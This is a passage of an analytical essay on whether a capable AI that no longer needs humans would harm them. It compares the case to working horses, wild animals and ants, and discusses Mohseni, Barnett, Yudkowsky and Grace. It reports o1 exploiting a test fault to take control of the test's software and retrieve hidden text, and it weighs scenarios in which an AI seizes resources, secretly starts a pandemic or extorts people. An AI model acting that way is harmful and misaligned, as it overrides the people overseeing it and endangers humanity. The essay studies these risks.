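Norway did better still, with a national fund now worth over $300,000 per person. It was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. Drago and Laine take this as evidence that good institutions can prevent the curse, but they doubt that many countries could build such institutions in time. They also expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to make revolt less of a threat.

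Norway's government looks after its citizens despite its oil wealth, but it still needs them. Oil provides only about 30 per cent of its revenue, and Norwegians have always staffed its army, courts and ministries. Norway is therefore limited evidence against the view that governments look after only those they need. Even the worst oil states need people to guard the wells. These cases show that governments that need their citizens somewhat less can behave very differently from one another, but no country has yet shown what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens at all.

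### Does a more capable AI need people less?

Mohseni assumes that an AI becomes more independent of people as it becomes more capable, but the model doesn't prove this. Mohseni accepts that exchange could keep protecting people if new tasks for them kept appearing, as the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have suggested.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the thinking around them. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but someone has to know which sum to do. AI can increasingly do both. A new task preserves human leverage only if AI cannot soon learn it too, and we can't infer that from people's experience with calculators.

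*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives a better reason to doubt that independence will rise steadily. It models the economy as a chain of tasks that are all essential. Even if machines did 99 per cent of the tasks in unlimited quantities, people's capacity to do the remaining 1 per cent would still limit total output.

In Mohseni's terms, θ would be zero as long as people alone could do even one essential task. AI could become far more capable without becoming any more independent. Its independence would jump when it learned the last such task, and people would have little warning because it would have needed them until then.

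In a simulation based on past automation in American business, Jones and Tonetti find that economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In another, where automation spreads through the whole economy as fast as it has in the computer industry, machines take over the last tasks and growth becomes explosive around 2060. These numbers come from a draft and are preliminary. They rest partly on asking ChatGPT which tasks businesses automated in the past, a step that Jones and Tonetti call heroic.

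Their chain includes everything that the American economy does, but an AI pursuing its own goal might need much less. It would need power, chips and repairs, but not schools or haircuts. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people still have to decide which calculations computers should do and which hypotheses to test. That work is essential as long as AI serves human purposes, but an AI with its own goal would already have a reason to prefer some calculations to others.

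Being essential as a group would not be enough to protect people either. If millions of people could do the last task that still required a human, they could undercut one another like the two towns, much as workers competing for the remaining jobs drive down wages in Korinek and Suh's model.

Other work may stay with people because it matters too little to automate. Restrepo wrote that much human work may never be automated, which Fortune (2026) reported as a claim that most of it won't be. In his model, people keep some of this work because so many are available to do it that hiring them costs less than using computers. They would have jobs but little leverage, because the economy could keep growing without their work.

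AI progress could also stop. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. A war that destroyed chip factories, or a public revolt against data centres, might keep AI dependent on people for much longer. But unless the interruption lasted, it would only delay people's loss of leverage.

Even if independence keeps rising, people might need a smaller and smaller share of the resources. At θ = 0.9, exchange can work if the resources people hold are more than 10 times as productive as before AI. That threshold rises to 100 times at θ = 0.99 and 1,000 times at θ = 0.999. An AI that still needed people would have some reason to help them become this productive, because it could then satisfy them with fewer resources. But Mohseni points out that technology can reduce the land, food and energy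 people need only up to a point.

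## What does the fate of working horses show?

Between 1915 and 1960, Americans largely stopped needing horses. In 1915 they kept about 26.5 million horses and mules, which supplied most of the power on farms and hauled goods in towns. By 1960 they kept about 3.1 million, 88 per cent fewer, although a horse could still pull as much as it could in 1915. Some writers on automation see this as a warning of what could happen to people.

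### From the peak to the low point

According to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*, the United States had 4.8 million horses, mules and donkeys in 1850, and that number had grown by half by 1860. Railways were spreading and taking over long-distance transport, but the number of horses kept rising until the 1910s.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar pattern in England. Some observers expected canals to put horses out of work, because a horse could tow about fifty times as much by barge as it could pull by cart. But cheaper transport led people to send far more goods, and demand for horses held up. Railways ruined the coaches that competed with them directly. Of the 29 daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, only one remained by 1833. However, passengers and freight still had to get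 to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

Anyone in 1900 could have pointed to this record as evidence that machines made more work for horses. The internal combustion engine was different because cars, lorries and tractors could eventually do nearly all of a horse's jobs. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives these figures for the United States:

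| Year | Horses and mules (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 |
| 1915 | 26.5 |
| 1920 | 25.2 |
| 1930 | 18.9 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1960 | 3.1 |

Tractors took decades to replace horses and mules on American farms. Early tractors had technical limits, and Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, describe a long period in which many farmers used both tractors and draft animals. In 1940 most farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, while only 5 per cent had a tractor and no horses or mules. Southeast AgNet (2026) reports that tractors outnumbered horses and mules on farms by the 1954 census.

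The number of horses later recovered because people kept them for riding, sport and company. Kilby places the low point in the 1950s and estimates that there were about 9.9 million horses, ponies, mules and donkeys in 2006. The size of the recovery is uncertain. Government surveys stopped giving an accurate total once many horses were kept for recreation, and the highest modern counts come from the American Horse Council, a lobbying group that benefits from large numbers. EquiManagement's *Trends in the Equine Industry* cites the group's 2017 count of 7.2 million. Even by Kilby's estimate, there was only about one animal for every 30 Americans in 2006, compared with one for every four in 1910.

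### Why owners stopped breeding horses

*Will smarter computers replace humans?* (Greenspun, 2008) quotes a passage from *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) in which the economic historian Gregory Clark describes the mechanism. The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924. Clark wrote that there was always a wage at which all of them could have stayed in work, but it "was so low that it did not pay for their feed".

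A farmer gains by keeping a horse as long as a year of its work is worth more than a year of feed, stabling and care. A year's work must be worth more than that to justify breeding a new horse, because the farmer also has to keep it until it reaches working age, which the Missouri Agricultural Experiment Station noted takes about four years. Suppose upkeep costs $100 a year and a grown horse works for 15 years. Those 15 years of work have to pay for 19 years of upkeep, so each year's work must be worth at least $127, even ignoring interest. If competition from tractors lowers the value of a year's work to $110, the farmer still gains by keeping the horses he has but would lose money by breeding more. Below $100, he would save money by getting rid of them.

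The horses may have kept a comparative advantage in some jobs throughout, but that did not pay for their upkeep.

Farmers cut back on breeding early. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper article from the 1920s, reported that about half as many foals were born in 1924 as in 1918. By then 43 per cent of farm horses were at least ten years old, and only 11 per cent were under four. Time reported that the Department of Agriculture was urging farmers to breed more mares. A 1936 editorial in the *Southern Planter*, reprinted by Rural NC History (2013), still warned that farmers were raising too few colts to replace their ageing animals. The warnings had little effect, probably because a farmer who ran short of horses could now buy a tractor.

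Horses also needed a great deal of land for feed. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that farm draft animals ate the output of about 22 per cent of harvested cropland between 1880 and 1920. The land that grew their feed peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915. A farmer who replaced a team with a tractor could use some of this land to grow food for sale.

As tractors spread, the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which should have made horses cheaper to keep and so protected them from being replaced. In the discussion under *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, its author suggests that other costs mattered more, since tractors did not make stables, vets or the farmer's own time any cheaper. The author accepts that this weakens the comparison with people, because advanced AI might lower the cost of nearly everything a person needs.

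### What happened to the living animals

Much of the 88 per cent fall came about through owners not replacing horses that died, rather than through slaughter. Horses commonly live into their twenties, and the fall took 45 years.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes Olmstead and Rhode, who report that many farmers kept their old animals after buying machines, partly because they were attached to them. In 1940, 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms, and federally inspected meat plants slaughtered only 6 per cent of that number. That figure is a minimum because it leaves out animals killed elsewhere. The share rose in the late 1940s and early 1950s, when the number of horses and mules was falling fastest, but it never reached half.

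Some owners kept animals they hardly used. In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, Csorba (1959) found that in the parts of the South with the most remaining work animals, most of the animals did very little work.

Owners' fondness often protected the horses they already had, but it did not lead them to breed replacements. A farmer could treat all his horses well and still be the last in his family to own one. Whether this harmed horses depends on whether an animal can be worse off for never having been born, which philosophers dispute. The horses that did live were probably much better off than if their owners had sold them all for meat as soon as they bought a tractor.

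### How horses entered the debate about automation

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1973, made the comparison famous. Leontief (1979) used the example of tractors replacing horses to show a flaw in the usual measure of productivity. In a 1983 chapter that Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, he predicted that people would become less important to production just as horses had. He argued that lower wages could delay this, as smaller oat rations might have delayed the tractor, but only for a time, because machines could keep improving while horses and workers could live on only so little.

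Leontief also feared that unemployment would keep rising from one business cycle to the next. It was above 10 per cent when he published an essay about this in September 1982, but the long rise ended soon afterwards (Conversable Economist, 2016). This failed forecast does not show that his comparison of workers with horses was wrong, though many economists concluded that it was. Someone who predicted the end of the working horse when railways arrived would also have seemed wrong for 80 years.

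After Clark revived the comparison in 2007, Bayesian Investor's review of his book, *Book review* (2007), used horses as a counterexample to economists who rely too heavily on comparative advantage. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) made the same point by replacing "workers" with "horses" in an optimistic passage about how most workers would still have useful tasks. It then asked what would happen to people without property if the world passed "peak human".

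The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee quoted Clark's passage in their book *Race Against the Machine*, as Angry Bear's *Machines Replacing Humans* (2012) notes. In their 2015 essay *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, they accepted that technology could make most human labour unnecessary. But they thought people could avoid the horse's fate because they own capital, can vote and can revolt. They also thought people would still want other people to serve and teach them.

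In all these versions, workers take the place of horses, and AI takes the place of tractors. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian of China at the Hoover Institution, changed the roles in a paper on the obsolescence of the horse, comparing humanity to the horses and a superintelligent AI to their owners. He argued that such an AI might benefit from people for a long time and then find better uses for the resources they live on, even if it did not dislike them. People are fond of horses, but not enough to keep growing feed for 26 million of them. Lowenstein concluded that governments should consider dramatically slowing or halting work on the most advanced AI.

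His version is closer to the problem of trust because it includes a stronger party that used to need the weaker one, whereas tractors never depended on horses.

Tabarrok replied that people and AI are far from perfect substitutes, whereas he thought engines beat horses by a similar margin at every job. But early engines were better only at some jobs, and horses and engines remained imperfect substitutes for decades, until engineers improved the engines. A tractor of 1920 was good at heavy ploughing but poor at lighter jobs, so farmers kept horses too. Horses could also heal themselves and reproduce.

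### Property

Horses owned neither the land that fed them nor the machines that replaced them. If they had owned the machines, they could have lived on the income.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee stress that people own all the private wealth in capitalist societies and could share the returns. But they also cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of the population has always owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5 per cent of total wealth. They describe one possible remedy, Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014.

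The ability to own property is the most important difference between people and horses as long as people own AI. The owners would have an income even if nobody needed their work, and they could share that income with everyone else. If an AI controlled its own machines, people's shares in the companies that built it might be worthless. Their land would protect them only if the AI respected their title to it, and the AI would no longer have to do that to keep them working.

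### Votes and revolt

Leontief joked that if horses could have joined the Republican or Democratic Party, Congress might have put all 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charged it to the military budget. More seriously, he thought governments would deal with technological unemployment by shortening working hours and supplementing wages from public funds.

Both proposals need a government that can collect the money. Governments can tax a company today because it has offices, bank accounts and staff within reach of the courts. An AI that could run and defend its own power stations might be much harder to tax, even if a majority voted to do so. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that relied on such an AI for revenue and policing would also have less reason to respect the vote.

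Revolt might still work where votes had failed, because people can damage what they do not own. Brynjolfsson and McAfee mention the violent protests against austerity in Greece, and Eibl and Hertog thought fear of revolt explained Oman's welfare spending. But the threat of revolt protects people only while the stronger party would lose a lot by putting one down.

People's most important advantage over horses may be foresight. No horse in 1910 could have known what a tractor would do, or stopped anyone from building one. People can see the danger and restrict AI while it still depends on them, when a vote or a strike has the most force, but they would have to act before they were sure it was necessary.

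### Learning other work

The tractor also replaced people. Steckel and White report that the number of Americans working on farms fell from 13 million in 1910 to about 6 million a century later, while the population more than tripled. Most of the displaced farm workers, or their children, found work elsewhere.

Horses changed jobs too, moving from coach routes to the streets around railway stations, but they eventually ran out of jobs that engines could not do. People can learn far more kinds of work than horses can. They can also use new technology, as Tabarrok points out, whereas a horse cannot drive a tractor.

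Using new technology requires equipment, and people may have to compete with AI for it. The author of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* sketches a simple model in which investors can either buy equipment for human workers or put the money into fully automated production. As automation improves, they spend less on equipping people. Suppose that two thirds of what equipped workers produce goes to labour. If the technology that people use improves by g per cent a year and automation improves by a per cent, wages grow by roughly:

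1.5g − 0.5a

If automation improves by 10 per cent a year, the technology that people use has to improve by at least 3.3 per cent a year to keep wages from falling. If that technology improves by only 2 per cent a year, wages fall by about 2 per cent a year and halve in about 35 years.

The model is only a sketch, but it shows a weakness in Tabarrok's argument. Better tools raise wages only if someone finds it worthwhile to give people those tools. An AI with no other reason to employ people would make the same calculation as the investors.

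A commenter on the post adds that horses may have become less productive once cities rebuilt their streets for cars. Similarly, an office worker who mainly deals with colleagues may find the job harder when most of them are AI systems, even though she is as capable as before.

### Control over having children

The number of horses fell because their owners chose to breed fewer mares. People decide for themselves whether to have children, so an AI could not reduce the human population in this way simply by losing interest in people.

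The freedom to have children protects people from being bred out of existence, but it could make the loss of usefulness more painful. Fewer foals meant fewer horses to feed, and those that remained could live out their lives on what their owners were willing to spend. If people went on having children while an AI economy took over land and energy, more people would have to share fewer resources, and parents might not have enough to raise their children.

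### From usefulness to trust

The history of working horses refutes the claim that economic laws guarantee every capable worker a living. Horses remained as strong as ever and had more work after canals and railways arrived than before, yet their labor eventually became worth less than their upkeep. This does not show that the same will happen to people, who may keep some essential task or control of the machines.

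We can learn much less from this case about trust in Hardin's sense, because a horse had no beliefs about why its owner fed it and the owner had made it no promise. Like Hume's rational creatures, horses also had no leverage to hold anyone to an obligation, even at the peak, when the country could hardly have run without them. People already have laws, votes and property, so they have more to lose than horses did and a better chance of keeping it.

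Many farmers did not sell their old horses as soon as they bought a tractor, so need alone did not determine how owners behaved. These farmers had a reason to keep a horse that was no longer useful, but we cannot assume that an AI would have a similar motive.

Affection had limits even among people fond of horses, since owners who keep them for pleasure choose the kinds that please them. Kilby describes the quarter horse, by far the most common American breed, as just what recreational owners want because it is medium-sized, fairly easygoing and cheap to look after.

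Wild horses show how protection can weaken when it becomes expensive. Until the 1960s, Americans could round them up and sell them for pet food. In 1971 Congress protected those on federal land, although hardly anyone needed them for work. Managers limited their numbers, and by 2006 the government was holding about 26,000 of them in pens and pastures. Keeping captured animals cost $20.1 million in 2005, about half the programme's budget. By then Congress had allowed officials to sell the ones nobody would adopt, with no restrictions on what buyers did with them.

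The Amish, a Christian group whose members still farm and travel with horses, are the closest example of a stronger party choosing to keep needing a weaker one. Kilby estimated that they had at least 47,000 horses and mules, assuming that they kept as many per person as Americans did in 1910. An Amish farmer has a practical stake in his horses only because his community has decided against the alternatives, and the horses have no say in whether it reverses that decision.

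## Are those who are not needed harmed or left alone?

Working horses depended on their owners for food and the chance to breed. Most wild animals can live without people, and people have little use for most of them. The way people treat wild animals is therefore better evidence of how an AI might behave if it had no use for us.

An AI that no longer needed people would have no stake in them, so they could not trust it on Hardin's grounds. It might still do them no harm, just as people don't bother beetles they don't need on a remote mountain.

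### What people have done to other mammals

*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues, estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as people and their domesticated mammals combined. The Weizmann Institute in Israel, where several of the researchers work, now puts wild mammals at about 60 million tonnes and people and their domesticated mammals at about 1,100 million. The imbalance is even greater on land, where people and livestock make up 98 per cent of the total weight of mammals, according to Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight* (2025).

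Critics have disputed the methods of these researchers' earlier work, using local counts to estimate that 158 wild species alone weigh 55 million tonnes. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answered that this estimate would require unreasonably large populations. Even 55 million tonnes would be only about 5 per cent of the weight of land mammals.

Wild mammals were declining long before 1850, and the early losses came largely from hunting. By 1900, according to Our World in Data, they were mainly competing with farms and livestock for land. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* attributes the present loss of biodiversity mainly to changes in land use and other human activities. Livestock take up more than a quarter of the world's land, and *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships* reports that pasture covers 70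 per cent of the deforested part of the Amazon.

In 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature listed more than 48,000 species as threatened with extinction, of the roughly 172,000 it had assessed. Habitat loss is the most common threat, though hunting, fishing, pollution, climate change and invasive species also contribute. Most of this harm is incidental. A rancher who burns a forest wants grass for his cattle, and would burn it even if no animals lived there.

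Two regional studies show how much wildlife can disappear. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* compares the medium-sized and large mammals that once lived at 73 sites in a dry forest region of Brazil with those living there now. Their combined weight at an average site fell from about 390 kg to 90 kg. The sites with the most left were in protected areas. In Zambia, *Underperformance of African Protected Area Networks* found 268 kg of wild hoofed animals per square kilometre in areas where people had settled and 1,755 kg where they had not. Some of that gap may exist because people prefer to settle where there are fewer large animals.

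### Useful, in the way, or neither

How people treat a species depends a good deal on whether they need it and whether it stands between them and something they want.

| Animal | Do people need it? | Is it in the way? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thylacine | No | Yes, on sheep pasture | People wiped it out |
| Deep-water fish | No | No | People mostly ignore them |
| Large whales today | Hardly | Hardly | Most countries protect them |
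| Broiler chicken | Yes | No | Very numerous and badly treated |

The thylacine was a striped, dog-sized marsupial predator in Tasmania. Farmers blamed it for killing sheep, and between 1888 and 1909 the government paid more than 2,000 bounties for dead ones. The species received legal protection only in 1936, when protecting it required almost no sacrifice, and the last known thylacine died in a zoo two months later.

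Many small fish live hundreds of metres down in the ocean and swim towards the surface each night to feed. Scimex's *Humanity is moving more over Earth than all wild land animals combined* reports that this migration, together with that of tiny drifting zooplankton, moves more biomass than all land animals do. Fishing fleets mostly leave these fish alone because they are expensive to catch and few people want to eat them. That could change if someone found a cheap way to turn them into feed for salmon farms.

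Poultry supplies about 35 per cent of the animal protein people get from livestock. Farmers slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, mostly broilers, which are bred for meat. Broilers grow so fast that many have trouble walking by the time they die, usually at about six weeks old. As with sheep, the farmer needs the flock but can replace any one bird, so he has little reason to care how it lives unless that affects its growth.

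Farmed animals might even benefit from no longer being useful. *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter* cites estimates that growing meat from cells could free up to 99 per cent of the land now used to produce it. The number of chickens hatched would fall sharply, but so would the number suffering, and wild animals might get some of the land back.

Mohseni gives the example of mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy and descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They have lasted because their hosts need them. One single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, acquired another way to do its mitochondria's essential work and then lost them altogether. They were lost without any hostility from the cell, because nothing preserved them once they became unnecessary.

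### Did petroleum save the whales?

Kerosene began to replace whale oil in lamps soon after drillers struck oil in Pennsylvania in 1859. According to a popular story, this saved the whales. If that were true, whales would be an encouraging example of a creature that people left alone once they stopped needing it.

Petroleum did not save the whales. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* estimates that the total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70 per cent since the 1850s, so almost all of the decline came after petroleum arrived. Scimex attributes the decline mainly to the loss of larger species, including blue, humpback and fin whales. Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century, when hardly anyone still burned whale oil for light.

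Kerosene replaced whale oil as lamp fuel, but manufacturers found other uses for the oil, in soap and margarine. Blue and fin whales had been too fast for men in rowing boats, but engines and explosive harpoons allowed whalers to catch them.

Needing whales in this way gave no one a reason to keep them alive. A whaler wanted the whale's body, and any animal he spared might go to a competitor. Hunters in the Amazon treated manatees similarly. *Analyses of historical documents reveal past trends of exploitation of manatees* estimates that they killed about 14,000 in the 52 years between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries for which figures survive. A hunter's relationship with his prey ends when he gets what he wants, so he does not have the kind of stake in it that Hardin describes.

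Governments stopped most commercial whaling only in the 1980s, after the large species had collapsed. By then, vegetable oils and petroleum had replaced most whale products, and many people had come to value whales for their own sake. Marine mammals have since recovered moderately, and both changes probably helped. It also helped that hardly anyone wanted to farm or build in the parts of the ocean where whales live.

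### A better trading partner

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, used this kind of evidence against the argument that an AI would keep people around because it gained from trading with them. They wrote that people already eliminate species of low economic value to make room for themselves, for instance by clearing a forest to build homes. They also cited Clark's account of working horses.

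One objection to the argument from trade is that it assumes an AI could not or would not eliminate people and replace them with a better trading partner. A builder can see value in a forest and still clear it because he thinks houses on the same land would be worth more. An AI could judge people's land in the same way.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's example is about creatures living on land that someone else wants. We can infer little from it about creatures that are useless but out of the way, like fish in the deep ocean, so the argument depends on whether people would be in an AI's way.

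### Why we don't trade with ants

People who expect an AI to have no use for us often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that ants could do many things we would gladly pay for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or carrying glue into a crack. She adds that we couldn't get this work by force, because all we can take from ants is their lives and food.

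Grace roughly estimated what it would cost to have ants clean a small cafeteria floor. An ant eats about 2 mg a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kg, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar. She allowed $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5 kg carcass in about three weeks, or 70 g a day, and she guessed that the crumbs on the floor weigh about 50 g. The ants could therefore clean it for $5 a day, while a human cleaner in the United States charges about $35 an hour. Cleaning is also one of the jobs at which ants have the least advantage over us.

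Grace concludes that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return. They may also lack the memory to keep to an agreement for five minutes. An AI wouldn't have these problems with people because it could talk to us. But Grace notes that ants can do things people can't, whereas AI may eventually be able to do everything people can. So an AI that learned to communicate with ants might keep trading with them after it had stopped trading with us.

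She is right that usefulness depends partly on communication, and that even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way. We would put a plate of honey in the garden if the ants agreed to leave the house in exchange. But communication has not protected the animals that understand us best. Horses learn commands and sheepdogs follow whistles, which makes them more useful to their owners but gives them no power to refuse.

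In the simplest deal Grace imagines, the ants leave and we don't kill them. The ants would be better off taking it, but they would have been better off if we had never built a house on their nest. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that when the stronger side can take what it wants, the weaker side's alternative to a deal may be death. An AI that can speak to us could offer us such deals, but that would not make them fair.

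Most of the harm we do to ants is incidental. In *Killing the ants*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes about creatures that we let die or suffer because we put something else first. We don't negotiate, because we don't think the matter is important enough.

### Barnett's case for being left alone

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AI agents some legal rights. In a discussion below the essay, Barnett considers the long run, when people contribute little to the economy and can hardly retaliate. An AI could then harm them more easily, but he argues that it would have less reason to, because they would no longer be much of an obstacle.

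He asks how often hunter-gatherers threaten his readers' goals. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments and had policies you strongly disliked, you might have good reason to oppose them. But they have no such power, and almost nobody gains anything by fighting them.

Barnett anticipates the objection that we harm wild animals even though they are no threat, because looking after them is costly. He gives three reasons why AI might treat people better:

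- People can negotiate, plan and make agreements, so it is easier to find a place for them.
- Today's AI systems may one day be weaker than newer ones, which could lead them to support a norm against harming less capable agents. People similarly protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old.
- People might enhance themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers, and so keep up.

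The first reason is sound, though limited, and Grace's point about communication supports it. The second depends on whom AI systems choose to protect. A young person will be old one day, but an AI will never be human, so it could support a norm that protects outdated AI and excludes people. The third describes a way for people to stay useful or powerful, but it does not show that they would be safe if they stopped being either.

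The example of hunter-gatherers also supports both answers. Few people today want to hurt them, but farmers, ranchers and settlers took most of the land where hunter-gatherers once lived. That loss is part of the reason they are no obstacle to most of us now.

An AI might harm people to stop them interfering or to get something they hold. Barnett's argument deals with the first motive. Some simple arithmetic shows how the second could change the result. Let h be the power people still have, from 1 (as much as today) down to 0 (none). Suppose that by attacking people an AI would rid itself of interference worth 4h, lose 10h because they would fight back, and gain resources worth v. Attacking pays only if:

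4h + v > 10h, or v > 6h

If people hold nothing the AI wants, v is 0 and the AI never gains by attacking, however weak they become. This is Barnett's case. If v is 2, the AI gains by attacking once h falls below a third. People interfere less by then, but they also resist less, and their resources are still worth 2. The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever resistance would harm the AI more than interference does and the value of what people hold stays fixed. If v shrank along with their power, to 2h for example, the AI would again never gain by attacking, because weaker people would also have less to take.

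### A little sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) argues against a related hope that a superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. He imagines the AI surrounding the Sun with collectors to capture all its light (a Dyson sphere). To keep Earth alive, the AI would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach it.

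The gap would cost the AI very little. By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance from the Sun, D, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πD². Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is Earth's radius. With R at about 6.4 million metres and D at about 150 billion metres, Earth's share of the light is:

πR²/4πD² = R²/4D² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares it to asking the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he does not give $77 to everyone who wants it.

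Leaving the gap open would take little energy from the AI, so even a weak reason to do so could be enough, but the AI would still need one. If it cares nothing for anyone on Earth, it has no reason to leave the gap open and a tiny reason to close it, since doing so would give it extra energy. Yudkowsky adds that even random generosity would be unlikely to help. If Arnault gave away his fortune in gifts of $77, he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more than 2.2 billion things someone could spend $77 on.

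This reply convincingly rebuts the claim that the size of the Solar System is enough to protect us, but it leaves open whether an AI would care about us. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that did care could easily keep people alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. But he doesn't think anyone knows how to build an AI that would want to provide that energy.

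The calculation also applies to a late stage, when an AI can already build on the scale of the Sun. Before that, it would have to build mines, factories and power stations on Earth, where people hold most of the useful land. Leaving people alone at that earlier stage could mean giving up far more than one part in 2.2 billion of what it could use.

Moving into space would ease this competition only if the AI left Earth's sunlight alone. *On Eating the Sun* explains why it might not. The Sun contains the vast majority of the matter within four light-years of Earth, and the next nearest star is about 4.25 light-years away, so an AI that wanted as much matter and energy as possible would have little reason to leave the Sun unused.

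### Goals that can be satisfied

All this assumes that the AI wants as much as it can get. Suppose instead that it wants 100 units of something and has no use for more. This AI would become easier to live with as it became more capable. If it could make 200 units with all the world's resources, it would need half of those resources. If it could make 1,000 units, it would need only a tenth and could leave the rest to people and still meet its goal.

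Mohseni calls an AI's goal insatiable if, as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes more valuable to it relative to that unit's value to people at their pre-AI baseline. An AI with such a goal would lose something by giving up any share of the resources. If it left people a fifth, it would lose 40 units at the lower level of capability and 200 at the higher one. Mohseni treats insatiability as a premise that could be false. It would not hold if technology reduced the resources people need as fast as the AI found new uses for resources.

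Yudkowsky expects AI companies to produce insatiable goals without meaning to. A company whose AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody would call that a failure and build another. Companies want systems that can cure cancer or do new engineering, and he thinks the training that makes a system good at hard problems also makes it persistent.

His example is o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI was testing whether the model could break into a computer program and retrieve hidden text, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found another fault that gave it control over the test's software, and started a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text.

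This is good evidence that the model was persistent, but weak evidence that it would keep seeking more without limit. Its task had an end, and printing the text completed it. Chess programs also contest every pawn, but they don't try to start more games. An equally persistent system would be more worrying if a company gave it a goal with no end, such as increasing the company's profits.

Yudkowsky has other arguments that don't depend on this example. Training may give an AI a hundred different wants, and if more energy could always serve even one of them a little better, the AI would always have a reason to get more. A lazy AI might build an ambitious one to do its work, if that were the easiest way to get what it wanted. An AI that wanted exactly 100 units might still use more resources to make sure it had counted correctly or nobody could take them away. These arguments suggest that giving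 an AI a safely limited goal is harder than it sounds, but they don't prove that most goals are insatiable.

The problem would be harder if there were several AI systems. If nine were content with a little and the tenth wanted everything, the nine would protect people only if they were willing and able to stop the tenth.

Mohseni agrees with Barnett in one case. If an AI's goal is limited and people want only to consume, satisfying them takes few resources and the AI has little reason to harm them. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI when it does something wrong. This could be a serious problem for the AI even if people used hardly any resources, because they might stop it from pursuing its goal. Barnett's hunter-gatherers are safe partly because they have no say in what the rest of us do.

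### What a fight would cost the AI

Even an AI that wanted everything might leave people alone if it would lose too much by taking what they have. Mohseni uses γ for what the AI would lose in a conflict, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources. An AI that is fully independent of people and does not care about them will leave them above their pre-AI baseline only if γ is greater than the share of resources they need.

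In the earlier example, people need a share of 0.2, so they would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of the AI's potential output. If they needed a share of only 0.01, being able to destroy just over 1 per cent would be enough. But if the AI's output grew tenfold and the damage people could do stayed the same, γ would fall to a tenth.

Barnett relies on this kind of deterrence for the near future. A commenter on his essay suggested that an AI might secretly start a pandemic if it expected to gain enough. AI systems don't get sick, and once people no longer do much of the work, a pandemic need not damage the economy that those systems depend on. Barnett answered that people will control most of the physical world for some time, so the AI would risk facing furious survivors.

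The commenter also doubted that bargaining would help. Both sides can usually find a deal they prefer to fighting, because fighting is wasteful. But the weaker people become, the worse the deal they would accept, until the AI could offer them a painless death in return for not resisting. Barnett answered that AI would create so much wealth that even extortion would probably leave people better off than if AI had never existed, with enough for a comfortable retirement. That is possible, but in Mohseni's model people can end up below their pre-AI baseline even as total output grows.

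### A small amount of care

A small amount of care might be enough to protect people even when an AI no longer needs them and they can no longer deter it. If sparing Earth reduces the AI's income by one part in 2.2 billion, even a faint preference for keeping people alive could outweigh the loss. The same preference might have little effect while the AI still wanted the land under their cities.

People's treatment of wildlife suggests that mild concern gives animals some protection but often gives way when land is valuable. In the Zambian study, areas where private investors or charities paid for conservation held 1,592 kg of wild hoofed animals per square kilometre, compared with 233 kg elsewhere. Investors may have chosen places that already had more animals, and some hoped to earn money from tourists or hunters. Even in the national parks, the total weight of large mammals was 74 per cent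 below what the land could have supported.

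## Can law, penalties or reputation take the place of need?

An AI that no longer needs people might still treat them well if betraying them would harm it in some other way. A court could fine it, people could damage its machines, or other AIs could refuse to deal with it.

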